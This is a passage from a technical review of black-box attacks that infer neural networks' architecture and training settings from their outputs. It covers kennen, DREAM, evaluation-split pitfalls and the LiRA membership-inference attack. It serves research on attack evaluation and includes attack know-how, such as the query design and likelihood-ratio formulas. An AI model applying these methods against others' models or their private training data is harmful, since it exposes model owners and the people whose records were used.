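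The score excludes the splitting attribute. No training network has four layers, so kennen-o would get the depth of nearly every test network wrong. Including those errors would obscure how well the metamodel predicts the other attributes when one takes an unfamiliar value, which is what the experiment measures. The results therefore concern targets with an unfamiliar value in an attribute the investigator is not trying to infer, and give no evidence about whether the metamodel can recognise a new value.

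### Normalised accuracy

Leaving attributes out makes raw average accuracies hard to compare. Batch size is one of the hardest attributes to predict, so an average that omits it is higher even if the metamodel is the same. Chance accuracy also changes, because a random guess is right half the time for dropout but only an eighth of the time for the number of parameters.

Oh and colleagues solve both problems by recalculating every average over the attributes that remain. Let R be the metamodel's average accuracy on the random split, E its average on the extrapolated split, and C the average for guessing. The metamodel gains R − C over guessing on familiar models and E − C on unfamiliar ones. Normalised accuracy is the share of the gain that survives:

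$$N=\frac{E-C}{R-C}\times 100\%$$

At 100%, the metamodel does as well as on the random split, where kennen-o's accuracy is only about 73%. At 0%, it does no better than guessing, and a negative value means it does worse than guessing.

Because N is calculated from averages, very different patterns can produce the same value. If ten attributes start with equal gains, an N of 80% could mean that each loses a fifth of its gain. It could also mean that eight lose nothing and two fall to chance, which would matter to an auditor interested in one of those two.

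### Results for kennen-o and kennen-io

The table gives normalised accuracy in percent, with 100 queries per target.

| Splitting attribute | Training models | Test models | kennen-o | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | any | any | 100 | 100 |
| Convolutional layers | 2 or 3 | 4 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| Convolutional and fully connected layers | 2 or 3 of each | 4 of each | 77.1 | 80.7 |
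| Optimiser | SGD, Adam | RMSprop | 83.0 | 88.5 |
| Optimiser and batch size | SGD, Adam; 64, 128 | RMSprop; 256 | 64.2 | 70.0 |
| Portion of training data | two quarters | the other two quarters | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| Amount of training data | a quarter | half or all | 81.7 | 86.8 |

*Whitening Black-Box Neural Networks*, the 2017 first version of the paper by Oh, Augustin and colleagues, reported results only for kennen-io and had no row for disjoint quarters. Its figures differ from these by at most 0.1.

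Kennen-o's accuracy falls most on networks whose optimiser and batch size were both absent from training. Averaged over the other attributes, its accuracy on the random split is 75.9%, which is 40.7 points above the 35.2% expected from guessing. On the unfamiliar networks, kennen-o keeps 64.2% of that gain, or 26.1 points, so its accuracy is about 61.3%.

kennen-io keeps more of its gain than kennen-o in every row, by 3.6 to 5.8 percentage points. Oh and colleagues conclude that it generalises better and find this intriguing, since its query images look nothing like normal digits. They leave the explanation to later work.

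Part of the difference arises because kennen-io starts with a larger gain, so the same loss in points is a smaller share of it. When the networks have more layers of both kinds than those in training, kennen-o loses 8.8 points of ordinary accuracy and kennen-io loses 8.7. With a new optimiser and batch size, they lose 14.6 and 14.3 respectively. In these two harder tests, kennen-io is better on unfamiliar networks almost entirely because it was already better on familiar ones. It holds up slightly better when only one attribute is new, losing 5.2 points with an unseen optimiser while kennen-o loses 6.6.

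The last two rows are harder to interpret because the portion of the data a network received also fixes the amount. Networks trained on half or all of the data have new portions as well as new amounts. If the score in that row had included the portion, nearly all predictions of the portion would have been wrong, and kennen-o would have had to do better on the other ten attributes than it does on the random split to reach the reported score. Oh and colleagues presumably left out both attributes.

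The row for disjoint quarters has the opposite problem. Every network in it was trained on a quarter of the data, so a metamodel can predict the amount correctly without using any outputs. If the amount counted, kennen-o's normalised accuracy on the remaining ten attributes would be about 74% instead of 83.5%.

That row also had fewer training models than the others. Two of the seven portions contain only about 3,200 of the 11,282 networks, so the training set cannot have contained 5,000. Kennen-o was still improving at 5,000 models, so part of the fall may come from the smaller training set rather than the unfamiliar data. A random split with the same number of training models would separate the two effects.

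### How much "not too damaging" covers

From these figures, Oh and colleagues conclude that failing to cover a few attributes is "not too damaging", though they also advise covering every value one expects to meet. On their conference poster, they describe a gap of one or two attributes as "okay" and put the remaining relative accuracy at 80%. That figure fits most rows for kennen-io, but kennen-o falls below it in two of the six. An attacker would need kennen-o to avoid sending conspicuous images.

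The test networks were new in only one or two respects. They shared the training networks' basic architecture, and all the networks classified MNIST digits with at least 98% accuracy and trained for 100 epochs with the same learning rate and momentum. The new values were also close to the old ones. The number of layers rose from two or three to four, and the batch size from 64 or 128 to 256. The unseen quarters of the data were more samples of the same digits.

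RMSprop is a harder case because it does not fall into a natural order with SGD and Adam, and the outputs of networks trained with it form a separate cluster. Kennen-o still kept 83% of its gain on these networks, so it had evidently learned something about the other attributes that did not depend on the optimiser.

But kennen-o loses about twice as much of its gain when a second attribute is new. The loss rises from 12.5% to 22.9% when fully connected depth is held out along with convolutional depth, and from 17.0% to 35.8% when batch size is held out along with the optimiser. No row holds out batch size or fully connected depth alone, so the table does not show whether the losses add up or make each other worse. No row has three new attributes, and no experiment reverses a split, for instance by training the metamodel on deep networks and testing it on shallow ones.

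A company's image classifier would differ from these digit networks in its skeleton, its task and most of its training settings. The 2018 results support some optimism that metamodels would work on a target from the same design space with one unexpected setting, but they are weak evidence for targets that differ more.

### New members of known ImageNet families

The experiment on photograph classifiers is more realistic in that Oh and colleagues did not build the networks themselves. The 19 networks comprise two versions of SqueezeNet, four of VGG, four of VGG with batch normalisation, five of ResNet and four of DenseNet. In each of ten rounds, they randomly chose one network from each family for testing and trained kennen-o on the other 14. They repeated this with ten random sets of query images and averaged the 100 runs. Accuracy rose from 90.4% with 100 queries to 94.8% with 1,000.

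Fourteen is a very small number of training examples, so outputs must differ strongly between families. The poster calls the task "leave-one-out family prediction", but the team left out one member of each family, never a whole family. When the target is VGG-16, the training set still contains VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19, which have the same design with a different number of layers. Even SqueezeNet, the smallest family, always has one member in the training set.

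A researcher testing kennen-o on a new family would need to make it predict another attribute, such as the presence of batch normalisation, or add the answer "none of these" and count how often the metamodel outputs it.

### Tests that hold out whole families

Several recent studies of language models do hold out whole families, although their tasks differ from kennen's. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, predict how further training will change a model's abilities. They put copies of the model through four short standard rounds of training and feed the measured effects to a regression. The method needs far more access than a black box allows, but its evaluation is unusually strict. In development, they trained the regression on two of the families Qwen, Mistral and OLMo and used it to make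 predictions for the third. Its mean squared error was 39.4% lower than that of a regression given only the model's current test scores.

Liu and colleagues then fixed their predictions for a fourth family, GLM, before looking at the answers. Two versions of the regression reduced the error by 71.8% and 78.3%, so on this measure the new family was no harder than the old ones. But for training on science, one version predicted the wrong direction of change for all 27 GLM states they tested. The team used the development families to write a rule for choosing between the two versions, and fixed it before testing a fifth family, Granite. The typical error on Granite was 0.554 with the rule, compared with 1.172 when predicting from current scores alone.

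Other studies report very different drops in performance. *LLMTrace* (2025) describes a detector that distinguishes text by language models from text by people. Removing every model from one family (Mistral, DeepSeek or Llama) from training lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by less than 1.5%. This is a counterexample to the idea that a new family must lower performance. However, the detector predicts a property that all the families share, since all their text is machine-generated. One of the three tests may also be easier than it looks, because the held-out DeepSeek target, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. If other Qwen models stayed in the training set, it still contained models related to the target.

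Results are worse for methods that predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) frames this task much like a metamodel's, with the answers to selected questions as the input and the full score as the label. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. Accuracy fell markedly when the test models were stronger than any in training, and few methods then beat the plain average over a random sample of questions.

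Unlike the 2018 protocol, this test separates training models from test models by the same attribute it evaluates, since a stronger model is by definition one with a higher score. That may explain much of the difference, because a regression trained only on weak models has no data on which questions strong models still get wrong.

### Relatives on both sides of a split

Near-duplicates can make a random split too easy. Oh and colleagues added 2,700 ensembles to a collection that already contained the networks inside them, and a random split puts about 44% of all models in training. If chance alone decides, the training set has about a 69% chance of containing at least one network from a two-network test ensemble. That network has the same architecture, training settings and data as the ensemble. The random split can also put a single network in the training set and another that differs only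 in its seed in the test set.

An extrapolated split does not have this flaw. An ensemble has the same depth and optimiser as its members, so a split on either attribute puts them all on the same side. Some of the drop in accuracy from random to extrapolated splits may therefore come from losing near-duplicates rather than from the unfamiliar value. In that case R is too high and normalised accuracy too low, so correcting for this would favour Oh and colleagues' conclusion. A fairer baseline would keep all the seeds and ensembles for each combination of settings on the same side of the split.

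Results from other fields suggest that the effect can be large. *Refnd* (2026) tested how well two models predicted the ability of peptides, short chains of amino acids, to kill microbes. With a random split, the predictions of a linear model correlated with the measurements at 0.60 and those of a neural network at 0.66. When the researchers kept related sequences on the same side of the split, both correlations dropped to about 0.51, and the neural network no longer did better. The ranking of methods also depended on the split in *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), a study of solar-cell materials. Tree-based methods did best when cells from the same recipe or publication could appear on both sides, and a neural method did best on the strictest split. A random split can therefore mislead researchers about which method to use, as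 well as about how good it is.

The problem is harder to avoid when the models come from a public repository. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) analysed about 250,000 Hugging Face models whose original pretrained model was known. They grouped these into Model Trees, each made up of one ancestor and every model fine-tuned from it. Just 20 trees contain half the models. If such a collection were split at random, most targets would have many relatives in the training set.

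Horwitz and colleagues also measured how much common ancestry can matter to a metamodel that reads weights. They trained a linear classifier to infer which 25 of 50 image classes each network had learned. It was 84.4% accurate when all 500 networks descended from one ancestor, even though that ancestor had trained for only one pass over the data. Accuracy was 50.2%, about chance, when every network started from its own random weights. Black-box metamodels may depend less on ancestry, since networks with quite different weights can give similar answers. A random split within a few trees would not show whether black-box metamodels depend less on it.

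Evaluators usually have the weights of their own example models, even if the eventual target is a black box, and can use those weights to identify related models. *The Reference Matters* (2026) describes a test on 2,988 image networks from three trees with identical architectures. A standard clustering algorithm sorted all of them into the correct trees without any information about ancestry. The researchers caution that other collections may not separate as cleanly.

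### Tuning on the test domain

A careful split loses its value if the researcher uses the test models to choose the metamodel's settings, such as the size of the reader, the length of training and the number of queries. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied this problem with image classifiers that had to work in an unseen domain, such as cartoons after training on photographs and paintings. Their software, DomainBed, compares three ways of choosing settings. The first is to test settings on images held out from each training domain, and the second is to hold out each whole training domain in turn. The third is to use images from the test domain, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call an oracle and do not accept as a valid benchmark.

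They trained 45,900 networks with nine algorithms on seven datasets. The simplest algorithm, which pools all the training domains and minimises the average error, reached 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains with the first way of choosing settings, 63.8% with the second and 68.9% with the oracle. Whichever way they chose the settings, no other algorithm beat it by more than one point on average.

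The danger is clearest in a dataset of coloured digits, where the relation between colour and label changes from one domain to another. Invariant risk minimisation is designed for this situation and looks for features that predict the label the same way in every domain. With settings chosen on the training domains, it scored 51.8%, about the same as the simple algorithm's 52.0%. With the oracle, it scored 70.2%. A researcher who compared 70.2% with 52.0% would report an 18-point improvement that users could not obtain, because they have no labelled examples from the unseen domain.

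Choosing settings by holding out each training domain in turn did worse than choosing them on held-back images from the training domains, even though the first method seems the best way to imitate a new domain. For the simple algorithm, about four-fifths of the difference comes from the coloured digits. The two methods differ by less than a point when averaged over the other six datasets, so the result is weak evidence against holding out whole domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not claim that using images from the training domains is the right way to choose settings.

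The same mistake is easy to make with metamodels. In the split on optimiser and batch size, many of the unused networks combine RMSprop with a batch size of 64 or 128. Using them for validation would tune the metamodel's settings to RMSprop, which is supposed to be unseen until the test. Validation should use only the familiar optimisers, for example by training on SGD networks and choosing the settings that work best on Adam networks. Oh and colleagues trained every kennen-o for 200 passes, so they did not use the test models to decide when to stop, but they do not say which models they used to choose the reader. Liu and colleagues cite DomainBed as their guide and choose all settings on families other than the one they are testing.

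### Counting families instead of models

A test on 1,000 models sounds precise, but the 1,000 models may represent only one new value. A thousand RMSprop networks show accurately how a metamodel copes with RMSprop. They show much less about how it would cope with the next unfamiliar optimiser, because RMSprop might be unusually easy or unusually hard. Suppose a researcher holds out G families with m models each and averages the accuracy ē over all of them. If the families are a random sample of those the metamodel might meet, the uncertainty of the average is

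$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{G}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Gm}$$

Here σ_b² is the variance in true accuracy between families, and σ_w² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result within a family. Adding models to each family reduces only the second term.

In an invented example, a metamodel is tested on five families of 200 models each. Its accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between families. Treating the 1,000 models as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points, but the correct figure is 4.7. Doubling the number of models in each family lowers it only to 4.6, while doubling the number of families lowers it to 3.3.

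By this count, there is less evidence than first appears. Each optimiser experiment in the 2018 table has one unseen optimiser, and the 100 ImageNet runs reuse the same 19 networks. Liu and colleagues' regression was wrong about science training at all 27 GLM states, but those states belong to one family, so the errors count as one unexpected result. Oh and colleagues could have held out SGD and Adam in turn, as well as RMSprop, with two more rounds of metamodel training and no new digit classifiers.

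## Target models trained on unknown data

Oh and colleagues wanted training models "expected to be similar to the target black box", and in both of their experiments the targets were trained on the same dataset as the training models. *DREAM*, by Rongqing Li, Jiaqi Yu and colleagues, measures how much accuracy a metamodel loses when the target's training data is unknown and proposes a method, also called DREAM, for recovering some of that accuracy. The final version appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* in 2024.

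### The fall from 80% to 40%

In the preliminary test by Li and colleagues, a kennen metamodel trained on cartoon classifiers was about 80% accurate on other cartoon classifiers. On classifiers of photographs or sketches, it was about 40% accurate, roughly the same as guessing (39.8%).

The two percentages come from a bar chart, and the paper describes the targets as three black-box models with the same architecture, one per dataset. If each bar represents one target with nine attributes, one more correct prediction would raise the percentage by 11 points. The 80% is still plausible, because kennen-o averaged 77.7% on eight of the same nine attributes in the 2018 study, with a random split. Li and colleagues' larger experiments, with 1,000 targets per dataset, also leave little doubt that accuracy on new data is low.

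### Two collections of classifiers

The larger experiments use two collections of networks. The first is based on PACS, an image dataset made to test how classifiers handle a change of style. Li and colleagues used three of its styles as domains: 1,670 photographs, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, all showing the same seven classes of object. The second, MEDU, covers four datasets of handwritten digits: MNIST, EMNIST, DIDA (digits from historical documents) and USPS.

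The networks vary in nine attributes. Eight come from the 2018 study: activation function, dropout, max pooling, filter size, the numbers of convolutional and fully connected layers, optimiser and batch size. The ninth is batch normalisation, an optional layer that rescales a network's internal signals. The options allow 5,184 combinations, and each network also has one of 1,000 random seeds. For each dataset, Li and colleagues used 5,000 networks for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

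The test uses a leave-one-domain-out design. When the targets are sketch classifiers, the metamodel trains on 10,000 classifiers from the source domains, photo and cartoon, and then predicts the attributes of 1,000 sketch classifiers. The reported scores are averages over ten runs. One run requires 13,000 PACS networks, which take about 45 days to train on a single graphics processor.

The PACS networks are poor classifiers. In the 2023 version of *DREAM*, their accuracy averages about 58% on photographs, 61% on cartoons and 54% on sketches, compared with 14% for guessing. Hardly anyone would sell access to a model this inaccurate. The digit networks are more realistic, with average accuracies between about 93% on DIDA and 99% on EMNIST.

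### How DREAM aligns the source domains

DREAM requires a target that returns probabilities over known classes. The attacker collects images of those classes from several sources and trains example networks on each source separately.

The queries come from all the source datasets in equal numbers. When the sources are photographs and cartoons, a set of 100 queries has 50 of each. Every network receives all 100, so its output vector has 700 numbers.

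A plain metamodel would predict attributes directly from these vectors, but DREAM first passes them through a small neural network called the generator, which turns the 700 numbers into 128 features. The same generator processes the outputs of every domain. Its name comes from generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, but here it encodes outputs rather than creating images.

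Each source domain also has a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a set of features came from its domain. Let G be the generator, D_j the discriminator for domain j, and O_i the distribution of output vectors from networks in domain i. Discriminator and generator compete over

$$\min_G\max_{D_j}\; V(D_j,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O_j}\bigl[\log D_j(G(x))\bigr]+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O_i}\bigl[\log\bigl(1-D_j(G(x))\bigr)\bigr]$$

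V is high when D_j gives high probabilities to features from its own domain and low ones to features from the others. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it, which moves the features of the other domains towards those of domain j. Because every domain has a discriminator, all the source domains move towards each other. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

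$$D_j^*(z)=\frac{p_j(z)}{\sum_i p_i(z)}$$

where p_i(z) is the density of features z in domain i. Once the feature distributions coincide, this equals 1/2 everywhere with two source domains and 1/3 with three, so the features no longer carry any information about the domain. Features of this kind are called domain-invariant.

A generator could achieve this by returning the same 128 numbers for every network, which would be useless. A second loss prevents it. Nine small classifiers, one per attribute, read the features, and the attribute loss is the sum of their cross-entropies:

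$$L_{\text{attr}}=\sum_{k=1}^{9}\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_k\bigl(y_k\mid G(x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here y_k is the true value of attribute k, and p_k is the probability that the classifier for that attribute gives to that value. The generator and the nine classifiers together minimise the full objective, V + λL_attr. A larger λ gives more weight to predicting attributes and less to matching the domains.

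Each training step takes 100 networks from every source domain. It updates the discriminators first, then the generator and the attribute classifiers together. Training ends when the attribute loss hardly changes from one pass over the data to the next. To examine a target, the attacker sends it the same 100 queries, passes the outputs through the generator and reads off the nine predictions.

DREAM trains its metamodel without using the target's domain. It learns similar representations for networks trained on photos and networks trained on cartoons, and relies on networks trained on sketches having similar representations too. Whether they do depends on the data, because the training objective has no term for sketch networks.

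### Accuracy on unseen datasets

Li and colleagues compared DREAM with six other methods. Their plain metamodel follows kennen-o, with fixed queries and with the source domains pooled as if they were one. A support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier, also works on the pooled outputs. The other four come from research on image classifiers that must work in unfamiliar domains:

- SelfReg draws features with the same label together across domains and pushes those with different labels apart.
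- MixStyle blends the feature statistics of examples from different domains, so that training includes intermediate styles.
- MMD, short for maximum mean discrepancy, penalises the distance between the feature distributions of each pair of domains.
- Spectral decoupling counteracts the tendency of a network to learn one easy cue and neglect other useful ones.

The table gives the average accuracy over the nine attributes in percent. Chance is 39.8 throughout.

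| Target's training data | SVM | Plain metamodel | SelfReg | MixStyle | MMD | Spectral decoupling | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: photographs | 45.4 | 47.5 | 41.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.4 |
| PACS: cartoons | 43.9 | 45.9 | 42.4 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| PACS: sketches | 39.1 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| MEDU: MNIST | 49.1 | 50.2 | 42.7 | 51.1 | 51.8 | 49.2 | 53.5 |
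| MEDU: EMNIST | 48.0 | 50.1 | 42.2 | 51.7 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 56.9 |
| MEDU: DIDA | 44.8 | 45.1 | 43.1 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| MEDU: USPS | 42.6 | 44.2 | 43.0 | 44.3 | 45.4 | 44.8 | 48.0 |

DREAM has the best average on each of the seven target datasets, 2.8 to 8.2 points above the plain metamodel. It is also best in 46 of the 63 attribute-dataset pairs. With 1,000 targets per dataset, the sampling error in these averages is about half a point, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

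DREAM recovers only a small part of the accuracy that the plain metamodel loses on unfamiliar data. If accuracy on familiar data is 80%, the gain over chance is about 40 points. DREAM keeps roughly 31% of that gain on photo classifiers, compared with 19% for the plain metamodel. The shares are 29% and 9% on sketch classifiers, and 22% and 15% on cartoon classifiers. These shares are approximate because the 80% comes from a chart and applies only to cartoons.

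The 2018 results allow a rough check on the digit networks. Over the eight attributes the two studies share, DREAM averages 49.9% on MNIST targets without training on any MNIST networks. Kennen-o reached 77.7% when it was trained on MNIST networks, and chance is 38.5%. DREAM therefore keeps about 29% of kennen-o's gain over chance, and the plain metamodel keeps about 21%. The two studies built their networks somewhat differently, but these shares are close to those for PACS.

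An attacker who wants one particular fact about the target model still learns little. DREAM identifies the number of convolutional layers 38% to 44% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Even so, Li and colleagues found that imperfect guesses can help in model extraction, where an attacker trains a copy of the target from its outputs. They used an existing method called MAZE to extract an MNIST classifier. The copy reached 68.5% accuracy with the target's own architecture, 45.9% with a random one and 62.8% with the one DREAM inferred, so the inferred architecture gave three-quarters of the improvement that the true one gave over the random one. But they report this result for only one target, whose accuracy of 86.4% is well below the 98% typical of the MNIST networks in the collection.

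### Whether the settings leaked the answer

Every PACS and MEDU dataset, including the target, has its own validation networks. Using the target's to choose λ would have been the mistake that DomainBed warns about. Li and colleagues say only that they tuned λ on "the validation set", but their estimate of the computation required counts 10,000 networks for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Each dataset has 1,000 validation networks, so the count of 2,000 fits the two source domains without the target.

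Two other details make leakage an unlikely explanation for DREAM's lead. The rule for stopping training uses only the training loss. In the 2023 version of *DREAM*, changing λ within a wide range had no clear effect on accuracy for any attribute, so a better-informed choice of λ would have improved accuracy little.

It is less certain how well the researchers tuned the competing methods. They plotted the features in two dimensions and found that MMD did not bring the domains closer during training, although its penalty is meant to do that. The penalty may have been too weak, and a better-tuned MMD might perform closer to DREAM.

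### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout was among the easiest attributes to detect in 2018, when kennen-o identified it correctly in about 95% of cases. When the targets are trained on a different dataset from the metamodel's, the plain metamodel gets dropout right only 50.1% to 52.5% of the time on all seven targets, barely better than chance.

DREAM reaches 59% to 65% on the four datasets of digits, and MMD reaches 56% to 60%. The other methods stay between 48% and 54%. Only DREAM and MMD match whole feature distributions across domains, so their higher results suggest that dropout still leaves a trace but that each dataset adds its own offset. The invented entropy example had the same structure, with depth as the source of the offset. The results fit this explanation well but don't prove it.

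Detection of batch normalisation transfers best. The plain metamodel detects it in 78% of MNIST targets and 81% of EMNIST targets, and DREAM in 82% and 91%. Both metamodels do much worse on sketch classifiers, where the plain metamodel detects it in 55% and DREAM in 73%.

The plain metamodel may have failed on sketch classifiers partly because it learned a shortcut. In the 2023 accuracy figures, the median accuracy of photo classifiers is 56.3% with batch normalisation and 63.6% without it. For cartoon classifiers, the figures are 59.9% and 64.5%. A metamodel trained on those two domains could therefore treat signs of low accuracy as evidence of batch normalisation. This cue would be almost useless for sketch classifiers, where the gap is only 1.2 points.

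### Missing classes, new combinations and other networks

In one of several variations on the test, Li and colleagues trained the source networks without two of the seven classes, dog and elephant, while the sketch targets were trained on all seven. DREAM's average fell only from 51.5% to 50.0%. It still beat the other methods, even though their scores came from the main experiment, where they trained on all seven classes.

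Another test excluded from training every combination of attribute values found among the targets. This matters because the training set in the main experiment may include a network with the same settings and seed as a target but trained on other data, which could make the target easier to classify. The researchers probably trained one list of configurations on every dataset, since the frequencies of attribute values among the photo and MNIST networks agree to within about 0.1 percentage points, far closer than two independent random draws would.

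With 3,000 training networks and no shared combinations, DREAM reportedly scored 51.5% on photo classifiers, compared with 52.4% in the main experiment. If correct, this would mean that twins hardly matter, but the result is hard to trust. Three of the nine attribute scores are identical to two decimal places to DREAM's scores for sketch classifiers in the main experiment, and the other six differ by at most 0.25 points. Separate experiments on different targets are unlikely to agree so closely, so somebody may have mixed up the figures.

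To test a larger change of data, Li and colleagues used targets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny photographs with 110 classes between them, five of which also occur in PACS. DREAM scored 54.6%, the plain metamodel 48.2% and MMD 51.7%. Both DREAM and the plain metamodel did slightly better here than on any PACS domain, although they had chosen these targets as "quite different". This may be because CIFAR has far more training images. In a separate test, DREAM's accuracy rose as the networks were trained on more of the PACS images, and levelled off at about three-quarters of them.

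DREAM also works on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. It averaged 47.2% on sketch targets, compared with 42.1% for the plain metamodel and 27.9% for guessing. The source networks in this test were also vision transformers, so the test doesn't show whether DREAM generalises from one architecture to another.

The most surprising result came when Li and colleagues widened the range of convolutional networks, allowing up to 11 convolutional layers instead of 4, up to 8 fully connected layers, seven filter sizes and a fifth activation function. The options for dropout, max pooling, optimiser, batch size and batch normalisation stayed the same. On those five attributes, with sketch classifiers as targets, the plain metamodel's average accuracy rose from 46.3% to 60.8%. DREAM had reached only 56.5% with the narrower range.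 A more varied training population may improve accuracy more than adversarial alignment does. But the targets changed too, and the attributes of larger networks may simply be easier to detect. Testing both metamodels on the same targets would show which performs better.

Training on more networks of the same kind did not help DREAM, whose accuracy fluctuated as the training set grew from 1,000 to 5,000 networks. In the random split, kennen-o was still improving at 5,000. The researchers suspect that noise grows with the collection. A simpler explanation is that extra photo and cartoon networks provide little information about sketch networks. More queries made no consistent difference either, according to the 2023 version. There are probably too few source domains (two in PACS and three in MEDU), but none of these tests varies that number.

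### Why new data does more harm than an extra layer

In the 2018 experiments, kennen-o kept between 64% and 88% of its gain over chance when only one or two attributes were new. When the target models are trained on unknown data, the plain metamodel keeps at most about a fifth of its gain, even though every attribute value appeared in its training.

The PACS classifiers are weak, but that is not the main reason for the poor transfer. A metamodel trained on the same domain still reached about 80% on them, so their attributes can be inferred from their outputs. Transfer is also poor between the digit networks in MEDU, which are accurate, even though MNIST and EMNIST come from related collections of American handwriting.

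Part of the explanation is probably that digit classifiers trained on MNIST end up computing nearly the same function, whatever their depth, because training pushes them all towards the same answers. An attribute then causes only a small deviation from a common pattern. A different dataset changes that pattern, and the change can be much larger than the deviation. The 2018 experiment with disjoint quarters of MNIST supports this, since kennen-o kept 83.5% of its gain when the images were new but came from the same source.

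The choice of queries adds to the problem. In 2018 every network received images from the dataset it was trained on. In DREAM's design, each network receives 50 photographs and 50 cartoons, so half of the queries are in a familiar style for a network trained on photos or cartoons. A target trained on sketches receives no sketches. If networks are more confident about familiar styles, every source network will be more confident on one half of the queries than on the other, while the target will have low confidence on all of them. No network in the meta-training set would have outputs like that, and matching photo networks to cartoon networks would not teach the generator to handle them. An attacker who guessed the target's style could add queries in that style, but the source networks would still have been trained on other data.

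### When alignment erases the attribute

Making domains indistinguishable can also remove information the metamodel needs to predict an attribute, and this is unavoidable when the attribute is more common in one domain than in another. Suppose that 50% of photo networks and 90% of sketch networks use dropout. If their features have the same distribution, any classifier that reads those features must predict dropout at the same rate r in both domains. Its error rate is at least |r − 0.5| on photo networks and at least |r − 0.9| on sketch networks, so the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points, whatever r is.

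Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they drew attribute values almost uniformly for every dataset, so no value's frequency differs by more than four percentage points between the PACS domains. Attribute values are less evenly distributed among real models. If most photo classifiers used batch normalisation and most sketch classifiers did not, perfect alignment would force many errors.

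Equal frequencies do not guarantee a correct match either. In the entropy example, one transformation matched the shallow and deep networks perfectly but paired networks with dropout in one group with networks without dropout in the other. If the outputs also reveal the domain, a generator can avoid this by subtracting a separate baseline for each source domain, but it has no learned baseline for a target from a third domain.

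The plots of DREAM's features cannot rule out that the method matches networks with different attributes across domains. They show that the features of networks trained on photos, cartoons and sketches are separate at first and mixed by the end of training, as intended. But the plots would look the same if networks with dropout in one domain overlapped with networks without it in another.

The 2023 version of *DREAM* warns that accuracy suffers when features are "excessively pulled close". Its example is filter size in EMNIST targets, where MMD scores 60.80% and DREAM 60.71%, but this difference is too small to mean anything. Batch normalisation in cartoon targets is a better example. The plain metamodel detects it 68.4% of the time and DREAM 65.2%, so alignment may have removed some of the signal. A direct test would compare the two on new networks from the source domains, where only alignment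 could cause a loss of accuracy.

### Neighbouring work since 2024

No independent replication or direct successor of DREAM seems to have appeared by October 2026. Most later studies of related problems either keep the assumption that DREAM drops or use no training population. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026), which covers information leakage from condensed training datasets, defines architecture inference as choosing from a known set of architectures. Helm and colleagues examine how the choice of queries affects classification, but only for targets from the training population.

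*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) presents an attack that recovers the sizes of the hidden layers in networks that use the ReLU activation function. The attacker guesses a size, starts to extract the network's parameters on that assumption, and checks for signs that appear only when the guess is wrong. The attack needs no example networks, so it works the same whether the target was trained on sketches or photographs. But it works only on the type of network it was designed for, and the attacker cannot infer dropout, the optimiser or the batch size from layer sizes.

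## Privacy attacks when shadow models do not match the target

Some privacy attacks also depend on shadow models, which are example models that resemble the target, to learn about the target's training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in that data. Distribution inference is an attempt to learn about the data as a whole, such as what share of the people in it were women.

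In membership inference, the attacker compares the target's confidence on one record with the shadow models' confidence on the same record. A mismatch harms this attack if the shadow models treat that record differently than the target does. In distribution inference, the attacker trains two groups of shadow models on data with different proportions of a trait, and checks which group's predictions on many records are closer to the target's. Here a mismatch does harm if it hides the trait's effect on the predictions.

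### How LiRA tests one record

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced LiRA, a likelihood-ratio attack that is the usual benchmark for membership inference. Networks tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, but some records are easy for any network. An attack that applies one confidence threshold to all records therefore flags many easy records as members when they are not. On a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, a single-threshold attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members were members.

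LiRA sets a separate standard for each record. The attacker trains shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of them have seen the record (the IN models) and half have not (the OUT models). Each model gives the record's true class a probability p, which the attacker rescales:

$$\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The rescaled values roughly follow a bell curve in each group, so a mean μ and a variance σ² describe each one. The attacker then queries the target, computes its value φ, and compares how likely that value is under the two curves:

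$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

A high Λ is evidence that the record was in the training data. An offline version needs less compute because it uses only OUT models. It flags a record when the target's confidence is improbably high for a model not trained on that record.

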